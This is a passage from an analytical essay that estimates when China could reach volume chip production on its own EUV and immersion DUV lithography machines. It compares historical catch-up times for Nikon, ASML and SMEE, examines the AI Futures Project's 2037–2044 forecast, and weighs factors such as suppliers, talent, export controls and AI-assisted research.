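SMEE has had steady sales only of machines that use 365 nm light, an older technology that factories still need for simple chips. It has only 4% of the world market for these machines, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. Most of SMEE's machines seem to have gone to packaging, where the patterns are much coarser than on the chip itself. In 2025 SMEE moved the packaging business into a new company, AMIES, to concentrate on machines for making chips. Rumours of a 28 nm machine have circulated for years. A shareholder announced such a machine online in December 2023 but quickly deleted the post.

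SMEE's main handicap was that good chipmakers had no reason to use its machines. Toshiba helped Nikon when the leading stepper was unreliable, but SMIC could buy ASML's machines, which were faster and gave higher yields. It would have lost money every month it used an inferior one. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had tested the domestic machines, but that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in a factory. Without production data, SMEE had little chance to find and fix the faults that kept customers away.

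Export controls have begun to change this. SMIC can no longer buy ASML's better immersion machines and has reportedly tested an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a newer Chinese firm. SMEE built its record up to about 2020 while competing against freely available imports, and a toolmaker with a captive market might learn faster.

It also started with weaker suppliers. Nikon had been grinding microscope lenses since 1925, and Canon had worked with the lamp maker Ushio since the 1960s. Ushio developed lamps for both firms' steppers, and by 1986 GCA was using them too. ASML had Zeiss as a supplier. Many of China's suppliers of optics and light sources grew out of universities and state institutes and had little experience making precise parts in quantity.

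### Catch-up times for three toolmakers

The times in the table start from Nikon's commission in 1976 and from the founding of ASML and SMEE. The dates for ASML's first two milestones and SMEE's first machine are the latest possible, so the true times may be shorter.

| Finish line | Nikon (1976) | ASML (1984) | SMEE (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine, including prototypes | 2 years (1978) | at most 5 (by 1989) | at most 9 (by 2011) |
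| Machine at a leading chipmaker | 5 years (Toshiba, 1981) | at most 11 (AMD, by 1995) | none for advanced chips after 24 |
| Market lead | about 9 years (level with GCA in steppers, 1985) | 18 years (2002) | not reached after 24 |

Catch-up times depend on the start date. ASML's rise took about 30 years if counted from Philips's first attempt in the early 1970s. Canon took 13 or 14 years to get from its first lithography system to its first stepper. It passed the American firms but was still behind Nikon in 1989.

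A country under embargo needs machines that its own factories can use in volume, even if it never leads the market. Delivery to a chipmaker is too early to count as reaching that goal. If the three- to four-year trial of Nikon's machine began with the delivery to Toshiba, Nikon needed eight or nine years to reach dependable production, about as long as it took to catch up with GCA.

Nikon and ASML each had a demanding chipmaker that used their machines in production, and both could draw on existing suppliers or in-house skills. SMEE had neither to the same degree. These advantages were not enough for two American firms, GCA and Silicon Valley Group, to regain the lead. Both had experienced customers and suppliers. GCA also received money and technical help from Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, and IBM supported Silicon Valley Group.

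Counting those two comebacks and Canon, there were six attempts, two of which ended in first place. The count leaves out firms such as Eaton and Hitachi, which sold lithography machines but never led, so the real success rate is lower. The two completed times, 9 and 18 years, are too few to give a meaningful average, and SMEE, which has not yet caught up, has already taken longer than either.

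## Estimating China's EUV date from ASML's history

ASML is the only company that has taken EUV lithography from research into chip factories. This took the industry 23 years, from the founding of a research consortium in 1997 to the first 5 nm chips in 2020. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate used that history to estimate when China could do the same with its own machines. Their estimates range from 2037 to 2044.

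### From a consortium to 5 nm chips

Researchers first printed patterns with EUV light in the mid-1980s. Commercial development began in 1997 with EUV LLC, a consortium of companies and American national laboratories, which ASML joined in 1999. According to the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, ASML chose EUV in 2001 from several options to succeed 193 nm light. A small group with modest resources set out to build a prototype that year, according to ASML's *Making EUV*.

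In 2006 ASML shipped two demonstration machines, one to the Belgian research centre imec and one to a university laboratory in Albany, New York. In spring 2008 the Albany machine made the first full-field EUV test chips, meaning that each exposure covered the whole area a production machine prints at once. In 2010 ASML shipped a pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, to an Asian chipmaker's research facility. Chipmakers started selling chips made with EUV nine years later, in 2019.

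Weak light was one of the main problems in those years. An EUV source fires a laser at droplets of tin, turning them into a hot plasma that emits the light. Each patch of photoresist needs a certain dose, so halving the source's power doubles the exposure time. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the NXE:3300, a later development machine, had 15% of its target power when it first shipped. The NXE:3400B, the production machine that followed in 2017, had 50%.

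Samsung and TSMC began using the NXE:3400B commercially in 2019 to make 7 nm chips. The first electronic products containing such chips came out that year (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). TSMC started 5 nm production with EUV in 2020.

### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

Nikon and Canon both sought licences to the American EUV research, according to the encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, and Japan ran its own EUV programmes in the 1990s, so neither company started late. The AI Futures Project thinks they stumbled later, in turning a machine that works in a laboratory into one that prints wafers reliably enough to make money for its maker and its customers.

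ASML spent well over a decade on machines that were not yet commercial. It could afford this because Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which wanted to buy the machines, invested in the company. Nikon would have had to spend a similar amount while it was losing market share to ASML.

### Two ways of adding ASML's years

The forecast's EUV milestone is large-scale commercial production of chips at 5 nm or better on Chinese machines. The immersion DUV milestone is the same, but at 7 nm. Making a few working chips under controlled conditions doesn't meet either milestone.

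One method uses the timeline of the whole industry, which took 23 years to get from the start of commercial EUV development (1997) to 5 nm production (2020). It adds those 23 years to the year China started, for which the forecasters considered two dates. Starting from 2015, when the Made in China 2025 plan made domestic EUV a goal, gives 2038. Starting from 2021, when Huawei took a central role in China's chip effort after losing access to TSMC, gives 2044.

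The other method matches China's best machine to a comparable one from ASML's past, then adds the time ASML still needed. The forecasters judged a Chinese prototype finished in 2025 to be about as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML's remaining time to 2020 was therefore 12 to 14 years, and adding that to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

They treated immersion DUV the same way, with two finish dates for the product method: 2015, when ASML produced a machine capable of 7 nm (the NXT:1980Di), and 2018, when TSMC began 7 nm production.

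| Machine and method | Years taken in the original history | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry | 23 (1997–2020) | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 (2008–2020) or 14 (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2037–2039 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 30 (1988–2018) or 27 (1991–2018) | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 8 (2007–2015) or 11 (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2033–2036 |

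The industry row for DUV uses 1988, when Nikon produced the first DUV research machine, and 1991, when ASML sold its first 248 nm machine. The Chinese dates are those of SMEE's founding and its first 248 nm machine.

The forecasters used the midpoint of each range as its median, which gives 2041 and 2038 for EUV and about 2035 for both DUV methods. They present these dates as starting points, to be adjusted for factors such as espionage, hiring from ASML, help from AI and China's weaker suppliers.

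### The prototype in Shenzhen

A Reuters investigation made the prototype public in December 2025. According to the summary in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), a team finished the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but has not produced a working chip. The builders used parts from older ASML machines and components from ASML's suppliers and from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how to copy them, and earn bonuses for putting them back together.

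Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) adds that more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates, and that SMEE is assembling the system. As of August 2026 the machine had not exposed a wafer. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Chinese research groups are also still well short of a commercial light source. One group, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light. Commercial use requires roughly 5.5%, so the group would need a laser about 1.6 times as powerful to produce the same amount of light. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts by another method, compared with about 600 watts from ASML's production sources.

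In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. At 15 watts, it has a fortieth of the power of ASML's sources, so each exposure would take 40 times as long with the same optics and photoresist.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two South Korean professors who suspect that Chinese announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said a South Korean company could describe its own light source for inspection equipment in equally impressive terms, though this would mean little for chip production. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business,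 has publicly confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026).

### Yuliangsheng's immersion machine

China is much further along with immersion DUV. Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 as a spin-off of the toolmaker SiCarrier. By most accounts SiCarrier has close ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine, meant for 28 nm chips, and that the company was aiming for mass production as early as 2027.

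Production began sooner than that, though on a small scale. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story from July, identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the first five had reached customers by the end of July. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

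In September the Financial Times gave a higher figure of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but that was for a different company, Yuliangsheng. The two companies share staff and an address, so the figures are probably two counts of the same programme and shouldn't be added together.

Summaries of the Financial Times story also differ on what SMIC is making with the machine. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* says the machine is using multipatterning to produce chips at the 7 nm level. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) says the tests involve simpler chips for now. That seems more likely, since engineers are still adjusting the machine, but both could be true if SMIC is running several trials.

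The machine is also not fully Chinese, since it uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to the Financial Times's sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the second-hand market, which could supply enough lenses for a handful of machines but hardly for hundreds.

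Aishengna has published no figures for speed or for overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. Overlay is critical for 7 nm chips because the repeated exposures of multipatterning have to line up. ASML's best immersion machine keeps overlay error to 2.5 nm and prints 330 wafers an hour.

The news from July and September barely changes the forecast, which already assumed a production machine in 2027 similar to ASML's NXT:1950i from 2009. If the machines built in 2026 are that good, the product method gives 2032 to 2035 for 7 nm, one year earlier than before.

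### How far the start dates move the answer

The AI Futures Project calls the ends of its ranges lower and upper bounds, meaning the earliest and latest dates each method allows. The industry range for DUV isn't wide enough for that. It combines the longer gap with the earlier start date and the shorter gap with the later one, which brings the two results closer together. The table shows all the combinations, including 2008, when China renewed its state lithography programme:

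| Chinese start | Plus 27 years | Plus 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, SMEE founded | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2008, new state programme | 2035 | 2038 |
| 2011, SMEE's first 248 nm machine | 2038 | 2041 |

The full range is therefore 2029 to 2041 instead of 2032 to 2038. The 2038 estimate is a fair comparison because it counts from the first 248 nm machine for both ASML and SMEE. The 2032 estimate compares the founding of a company with the delivery of a research machine. Counting from ASML's founding in 1984 would give an interval of 34 years and a date of 2036.

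The EUV estimate is just as sensitive to the choice of start date. If we count from 2001, when ASML committed itself to EUV, the gap is 19 years and the industry method gives 2034 to 2040. If we count from the first experiments in the mid-1980s, the gap is about 35 years and the same Chinese dates lead to the 2050s. The 1997 consortium is a sensible starting point between the two, but choosing it is still a judgment call.

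The product method doesn't require start dates, but it depends on how well the machines match. China's prototype arguably corresponds to ASML's progress before 2006, because ASML's demonstration machines were good enough to ship to outside laboratories that year, while China's prototype had not exposed a wafer more than a year after its completion. Matching the prototype to 2004 instead would move the estimated date to 2041.

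The prototype's foreign parts make it harder to match with a stage in ASML's history. A prototype with salvaged components shows that its builders can assemble and run an EUV machine, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese companies can make the parts. The forecasters allowed for this by matching the prototype with ASML's demonstration machines. Matching it with the NXE:3100 of 2010 would have given 2035. Nobody can say with much confidence how many years this correction should add.

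For DUV, 2015 is probably a better finish date than the date of TSMC's 7 nm production, because TSMC had to develop the chips as well as wait for the machines. SMIC has already been making 7 nm chips on imported machines for several years, so a Chinese machine only has to become good enough to replace the imported ones. This favours 2033, the earlier end of the product range.

### One success out of three attempts

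All four ranges rest on the history that ended with ASML's success, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that the latest date should be "never", because nothing guarantees that China will manage to build these machines. The history of EUV supports this objection, since three established lithography companies pursued the technology and two of them, Nikon and Canon, did not finish. The 23-year figure comes from ASML alone.

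A chance of failure also makes the median date later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China never reaches volume production with its own EUV machines. The median, the year by which China has a 50% chance of succeeding, is then the year by which 62.5% of successful attempts would have finished (0.5/0.8). That is later than the midpoint of a range that assumes success.

The Chinese government is less likely to give up on EUV than Nikon and Canon were. Those companies could stop and go on selling older machines, while China has no other source of EUV machines and doesn't need its programme to make a profit. The programme could still fail to produce a working machine.

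### If China moves faster than ASML did

Both methods assume that China will go through each stage as slowly as ASML did, an r of 1. But ASML was inventing the machine. It tried liquid xenon in its light source before changing to tin, for example, and China can go straight to tin. The finish line is a fixed level of technology, so a different r simply divides the remaining 12 or 14 years:

| r | From a 2008-level prototype | From a 2006-level prototype |
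|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2041 | 2044 |
| 1 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 1.5 | 2033 | 2034 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2032 |

Volume production by 2030 would require an r of 2.4 to 2.8, and production by 2028 would require 4 or more. Samsung reached an r of about 1.6 in memory chips, and it had free access to foreign machines.

China may already have been moving faster than ASML did. If its serious effort began in 2021 and produced a machine at ASML's 2006 or 2008 level by 2025, it covered 9 to 11 years of ASML's history in four, an r of 2.3 to 2.8. At ASML's pace, China would have been only at the 2001 stage in 2025, with a team but no prototype. This progress is hard to reconcile with the forecast's latest date for volume production, 2044, which would require China to slow to an r of about 0.7 after 2025. Such a slowdown is possible, but the forecast gives no reason to expect it.

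Assuming that the early pace will continue would be just as rash. Former ASML employees and second-hand parts helped China most with the first machine. ASML had a pre-production machine by 2010 but needed ten more years to reach 5 nm production. More of that time probably went into improving power and reliability than into choosing between designs, so knowing which designs failed saves less time at that stage. An r between 1 and 1.5 seems reasonable for the remaining work, which puts volume production between 2033 and 2039 if the match is right and the effort succeeds.

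### First chips and commercial volume

The official target of 2028 looks at first as if it contradicts the forecast by about ten years. But the target is for the first chips, and the forecast is for commercial volume. ASML's demonstration machine made test chips in 2008, 12 years before EUV reached 5 nm production. If the chips that China's government wants by 2028 are roughly comparable, ASML's pace gives these dates for the later stages:

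| Stage | ASML | First chips in 2028 | First chips in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test chips | 2008 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Pre-production machine | 2010 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Production machine | 2017 | 2037 | 2039 |
| First chips on sale | 2019 | 2039 | 2041 |
| 5 nm chips in volume | 2020 | 2040 | 2042 |

Even if China meets its target, volume production at ASML's pace would come slightly later than the product method predicts. The two dates are compatible. The AI Futures Project points out a similar problem with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asks when China will build a "fully functional" EUV machine. A single prototype might resolve the question many years before a factory could depend on such machines.

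Reports on the immersion machine, published within days of each other in July 2026, confused first deliveries with large-scale production. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the first deliveries as discrediting the month-old forecast, although the forecast was about commercial scale. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gave 2038 for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm, the same year as the forecast's latest date for large-scale production.

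Chinese industry leaders have been more cautious. A group of academics and executives, including the heads of the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC, proposed goals for the national plan that runs to 2030. They called for stable production at 14 nm with Chinese equipment, but only a trial line at 7 nm.

However, a government that needs AI chips might not wait for commercial production. South Korean experts cited in ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) expect first yields of 10–20% from the Chinese immersion machine, while a profitable factory needs about 90%. At 15%, a factory has to process six times as many wafers for each good chip as at 90%. If China accepted that expense, it would have some advanced chips from its own machines years before the forecast's dates. The number of machines would limit its output, since the 20 planned for 2027 are about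 15% of what ASML delivers in a year.

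## Where the precedents mislead for EUV-era manufacturing

Samsung and TSMC learned to run machines that other companies had built, and ASML learned to build EUV machines. China has to do both to make chips with its own EUV machines, so none of the earlier cases is a close match. The same difference can also matter for one case and not another. For example, the complexity of an EUV machine makes Samsung's ten years far too short an estimate, but ASML's 23 years already include the time spent mastering it.

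### Every successful follower bought the best machines

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all bought the leading chipmaking machines of their day, and firms in each went on to lead the world in some type of chip. The Soviet Union and East Germany could not buy them legally, and neither reached volume production at a competitive yield. Both also had planned economies, however, which weakens the comparison. China failed to reach the frontier in logic even when it could buy almost any machine it wanted.

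China's own record is better evidence. Its r was about 0.4 while its factories had mostly old equipment, and about 3 after foreign-backed companies had equipped new factories with modern machines. Those companies also brought experienced engineers, so the machines explain only part of the jump. But a new machine also comes with know-how, because the manufacturer installs it, adjusts it and sends people when it breaks. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports around 10,000 customer support staff.

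Losing access to EUV machines has delayed SMIC by only about a year so far, but it still has its other foreign machines. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast in March 2026 that all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production used ASML's DUV machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, and they could last for decades with proper maintenance. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

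The small delay so far is therefore a poor guide to nodes that need EUV. Lack of tool access clearly makes estimates based on Samsung or TSMC too short. We can't tell from these cases by how many years, because no follower has ever reached the frontier without foreign machines.

### Suppliers without rivals

ASML says it gets about 80% of its materials from outside suppliers, some of which have no equal. Zeiss makes all of its optics. According to longform.social, ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods from Zeiss in 2025, and its annual report warns that it would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain its capacity. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which makes its light sources. The AI Futures Project reports that ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

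Nikon faced nothing like this in 1980, since it made its own lenses and could buy lamps in Japan. ASML did, and its 23 years include the time its suppliers needed to develop the parts. But Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf already led their fields when work on EUV began, and Chinese suppliers are starting from further back.

The optics show the gap most clearly. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine, each coated with many extremely thin layers, and a defect in any layer can ruin the image. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a mirror takes months to produce, and that China's prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss.

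A machine also can't be finished until its last component is ready. Suppose five difficult components each have an 80% chance of being ready by a certain year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five will be ready is 0.8^5, or about 33%. But one government programme funds most of the work, so delays are probably correlated and the true figure is higher, though still below 80%. Supplier depth therefore pushes the forecast date later, even when the forecast is based on ASML's history. The evidence is good for optics but thin for most other parts, because nobody outside China has a full list of what Chinese suppliers can make.

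### Photoresist, inspection and the rest of the factory

South Korea imported 90% of its raw materials in 1989 and still took the lead in memory two or three years later, but its suppliers were free to sell to it. China depends at least as heavily on imports for some materials, and its suppliers might have to stop selling to it. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresists used with DUV light and have barely begun work on resists for EUV. Even with its own EUV machine, China would still be vulnerable to an embargo if the machine needed Japanese photoresist.

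Export controls also cover advanced machines for deposition, etching and measurement. In January 2025 the Netherlands extended its controls to more inspection and measurement systems. Without good inspection machines, a factory finds its mistakes late. ASML says one of its newest inspection systems can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests on finished wafers.

EUV makes these restrictions more effective. Nikkei Asia's *Semiconductor Tech Trends Favor China in the Long Term* (2020) explains that a factory adopting EUV has to change many of its other steps to suit it, which requires more advanced equipment from fewer possible suppliers.

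Chinese toolmakers have done much better outside lithography, and local factories now buy many of their etching, deposition and cleaning machines. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that these toolmakers outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, which is easy to do because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment. Companies can develop all these products at the same time as the lithography machine, so a product would delay EUV production only if it took longer than the machine. Photoresist and inspection equipment seem most likely to do so.

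### Will Chinese factories use Chinese machines?

Nikon improved its first steppers with the help of Japanese chipmakers, but SMEE got almost no such help. ASML worked so closely with TSMC on EUV that a TSMC director called the two companies "one team", as the AI Futures Project notes. Chinese chipmakers may be less useful partners even when they are willing. Engineers at an inexperienced factory find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step ruined a wafer, and a low-yield process leaves fewer good wafers to test with.

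But chipmakers avoided SMEE's machines mainly because they could buy ASML's, and they can't buy ASML's EUV machines. SMIC risks only money, staff time and wafers by trying a poor Chinese EUV machine. Factories have become less reluctant to use Chinese machines even in immersion DUV, where some imports are still available. The Straits Times lists SMIC, Hua Hong (another large foundry) and CXMT as the planned recipients of Aishengna's first machines.

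SMEE's 24 years without a breakthrough are therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to EUV. The evidence for this is still slight, because a delivered machine may spend years in testing. Ahn Jin-ho, the EUV specialist Jo quotes, recalls the excitement over a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago and has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

### Dearer factories and richer backers

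A leading-edge factory costs more than $30 billion, while entering the industry in 1983 cost about $50 million. That is 600 times as much, or roughly 190 times after inflation. Patel estimates that a single EUV machine costs $300 million to $400 million, which is at least six times the 1983 cost of entry before adjusting for inflation.

High costs favour the leader, which can spread them over more sales. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025 and SMIC's was $8 billion in 2024, a ratio of about 15 to 1. The ratio was 16 to 1 in 2003. SMIC is much larger than it was then, but its ability to pay for the next process has not improved much relative to TSMC's.

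China's government can make up some of the difference. The third round of the Big Fund raised about $47 billion, around 30 times the total budget of Japan's VLSI project after adjusting for inflation. ASML's total research spending in 2025 was €4.7 billion. CSIS mentions an announcement of $43 billion for domestic EUV development alone, but that figure probably refers to the whole fund, since it would otherwise take up most of the money meant for the entire industry.

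China's home market is also unusually large. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 EUV machines a year, while early demand for ASML's machines was in the tens. A supplier of mirrors or lasers can justify a much larger investment if it expects to equip 100 machines a year.

It is doubtful how much time money and demand save. Public money was a small part of Japan's success, it did not help Western Europe catch up, and in China much of it went to factories that never made a chip. Money and demand do more to keep a programme from being abandoned, as the EUV programmes at Nikon and Canon were. They should therefore raise the estimated chance that China succeeds more than they bring forward the expected date of success.

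### What a second mover saves

China's engineers already know that EUV lithography works in a factory and know the general design, whereas ASML had to find out whether it could work. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the Chinese engineers "aren't starting from zero". According to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?*, they are somewhere between ASML's first prototype of 2001 and its pre-production machine of 2010, and are likely to cover those nine years of development much faster than ASML did.

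*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to upgrade its fighter jets to match American ones. Some of the chip cases fit this argument. For instance, the Soviet copy of IBM's System/360 took longer than the original.

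The argument about fighters applies less well to a lithography machine. A fighter has to beat the enemy's current fighter, so the standard it must meet keeps rising. A Chinese EUV machine is useful as soon as it reaches the level ASML reached around 2020, however far ahead ASML is by then. It also doesn't have to be an exact copy. According to Reuters, the builders of the Shenzhen prototype failed to match the size of ASML's machine and made theirs many times larger to get more power. A state with plenty of factory space can accept a larger machine.

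Knowing the design saves the most time early on. Patel says ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production, because the machines were not yet accurate or reliable enough. He expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 without being able to make many of them. If China then takes as long as ASML did, mass production would start between 2035 and 2037.

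China could also try a different design. A group at Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, in which very short bunches of circulating electrons emit the light. The group has reportedly received funding for a test site. If this worked, it could solve the problem of weak light sources. But nobody has used such a source in a chip factory, so for that part of the machine China would give up the advantage of following a proven design.

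### Experienced people, stolen documents and old parts

Hiring experienced engineers is a reason to expect China to move faster than ASML did, because ASML could not hire anyone who had already built a commercial EUV machine. Samsung, TSMC and SMIC also relied on engineers who had learned their trade elsewhere, so hiring is no reason to expect China to move faster than they did.

China's prototype depended on former ASML employees. The AI Futures Project cites a 2021 survey of only seven experts by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. The experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined.

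The goal is a machine like ASML's of about 2020, so the recruits' knowledge should stay useful for a long time. But their knowledge has gaps, because ASML lets only selected employees see EUV information and buys most of its parts. Someone can know how to assemble and align the machine without knowing how Zeiss polishes a mirror, which would explain why the prototype can produce EUV light but has poor optics.

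Secrecy may also prevent them from using some of what they know. Reuters reports that Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another and that few employees know how far the work extends. Secrecy led Soviet institutes to duplicate each other's work.

Espionage helps mainly with written knowledge, and companies don't write everything down. ASML itself has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts to keep its early-1990s machines running as experienced engineers retired. The Soviet Union acquired Western documents and machines on a large scale for more than a decade and did not catch up. Stolen information could still save China months or years on particular problems, but outsiders have no good way to estimate the time saved.

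Second-hand parts are useful for learning and for building a first machine, but they can't supply a production line that makes 100 machines a year. All three factors therefore bring forward the date of a working prototype more than the date of volume production.

### A leader that slows down

Yukio Sakamoto, who had run memory-chip businesses in several countries, joined the Chinese group Tsinghua Unigroup in 2019 to set up a DRAM business. In 2020 he told Nikkei Asia that latecomers now had a better chance because transistors were approaching physical limits and progress was slowing. He had an interest in saying so, but the slowdown is real. According to the article, the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor, was about 18 nm long in TSMC's 7 nm chips and at most 32 nm long in the older 32 nm generation. The gate had therefore shrunk by less than half, while the number in the generation's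 name had fallen by 78%. ASML's chief executive also says in the 2025 report that two-dimensional shrinking is slowing.

A follower catches up sooner when the leader slows down, so Sakamoto's argument is a good one about parity with TSMC. Forecasters are mistaken to apply it to the EUV date, when China reaches 5 nm production with its own machines. That level is fixed, so a slower leader doesn't change how long China needs to reach it.

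The leader in AI chips can keep improving them through better design and faster connections between chips, even when its transistors hardly shrink. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use the same generation of manufacturing, but Patel says Blackwell has about 20 times the throughput on some large language models at a given speed per user.

Sakamoto, who had been hired to make DRAM, also predicted that it probably would not need EUV, but the leading DRAM makers now use EUV for some layers. The same article was right about flash memory, where YMTC reached the frontier two years later by stacking more layers.

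### How much AI could speed up the work

No earlier follower had AI systems that could help with research. In lithography, much of the work these systems could do is software. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and chipmakers use simulations to correct the distortions that occur when light prints a pattern. ASML already uses machine learning to make its simulations faster and more accurate.

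The AI Futures Project thinks the coding agents of mid-2026 could already help with such work. Better simulations could later replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run others faster, but the forecasters expect physical experiments to keep limiting much of the research.

Those experiments are slow. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes up to six months, according to ASML. At six months each, a factory could complete only 24 full production runs in 12 years if each had to wait for the results of the last. In practice, engineers run many experiments at once and can check a printed pattern long before the chip is finished. But they learn the final yield only at the end, and a new mirror still takes months to make.

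A simple formula shows what this limit means. If a share p of the development time goes to work that AI can speed up by a factor s, a project that would have taken T years takes

T × (1 − p + p/s) years.

For the 12 years that ASML needed to get from its 2008 machine to 5 nm production, the results are:

| Share of time that AI can speed up | AI makes that work 5 times as fast | AI makes it instant |
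|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.6 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 7.2 years | 6 years |
| 75% | 4.8 years | 3 years |

The share of the work that AI can do matters much more than how fast AI does it. If that share is 25%, even an AI that did its part instantly would save only three years. Nobody has measured the share for lithography, so AI justifies widening the range of estimates towards earlier dates but not picking a particular date. ASML also expects AI to speed up its own research, which would matter for reaching parity with ASML but not for reaching a fixed goal such as 5 nm.

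### When cost hardly matters

Samsung, Nikon and ASML had to sell at prices customers would pay. A government that wants AI chips for strategic reasons can accept heavy losses on production. The usual measure of catching up, volume production at a competitive yield, may therefore be the wrong one.

Patel's figures show that the price of lithography machines matters little to a buyer who badly wants AI. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power costs about $50 billion. Making its chips within a year takes about three and a half EUV machines, which cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% as much. If Chinese machines cost ten times as much for the same work, the total would rise by about $11 billion, or 22%, which a determined government could afford.

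Money helps less with a low yield, because replacing the wasted wafers takes more machines of every kind, and China can build only a few lithography machines a year. Ignoring cost therefore brings the first useful chips sooner but does little to hasten large-scale production.

### Substitutes for EUV

China can get some of the benefits of EUV without it. SMIC already uses multipatterning to print finer features than immersion DUV can in one exposure. Huawei puts two pieces of silicon in one package to make a larger processor, and it can connect more processors in a cluster.

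Multipatterning needs more exposures per wafer, so each immersion machine can process fewer wafers. A cluster of weaker chips has to send more data from chip to chip, which is slow. By Patel's rough figures, data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. The weaker the chips, the more of them share a task and the more time they spend waiting for data. Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work.

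Patel doubts that China can close the gap through better packaging, because anything a company can do with packaging at 7 nm, its rivals can do at 3 nm. This is a good objection if the goal is parity with Nvidia, but only the absolute amount of computing power matters for whether China can train and run powerful AI systems at all, and better packaging adds to that. Blackwell's gains over Hopper are encouraging for Huawei because Nvidia made them without a finer process, although Patel thinks some of Nvidia's later improvements would not be possible at 7 nm.

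These methods all rely on immersion DUV, so it matters more when China can make its own immersion machines. Patel thinks China might be able to make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, but calls any such number "a shot in the dark". Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027.

### From machines to chips per year

AI needs chips in very large numbers, so a first working chip is a poor sign of how much computing power a country will have. In an extreme example, Hangzhou's city government announced an electron-beam machine in 2025 that it said could draw lines 8 nm wide, as fine as ASML's most advanced EUV machines can print and finer than its standard ones can. But the beam draws the pattern point by point, which CSIS says is far too slow for mass production.

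The yearly output of good chips from a set of EUV machines is

machines × wafers per hour × uptime × 8,760 hours ÷ EUV exposures per wafer × chips per wafer × yield.

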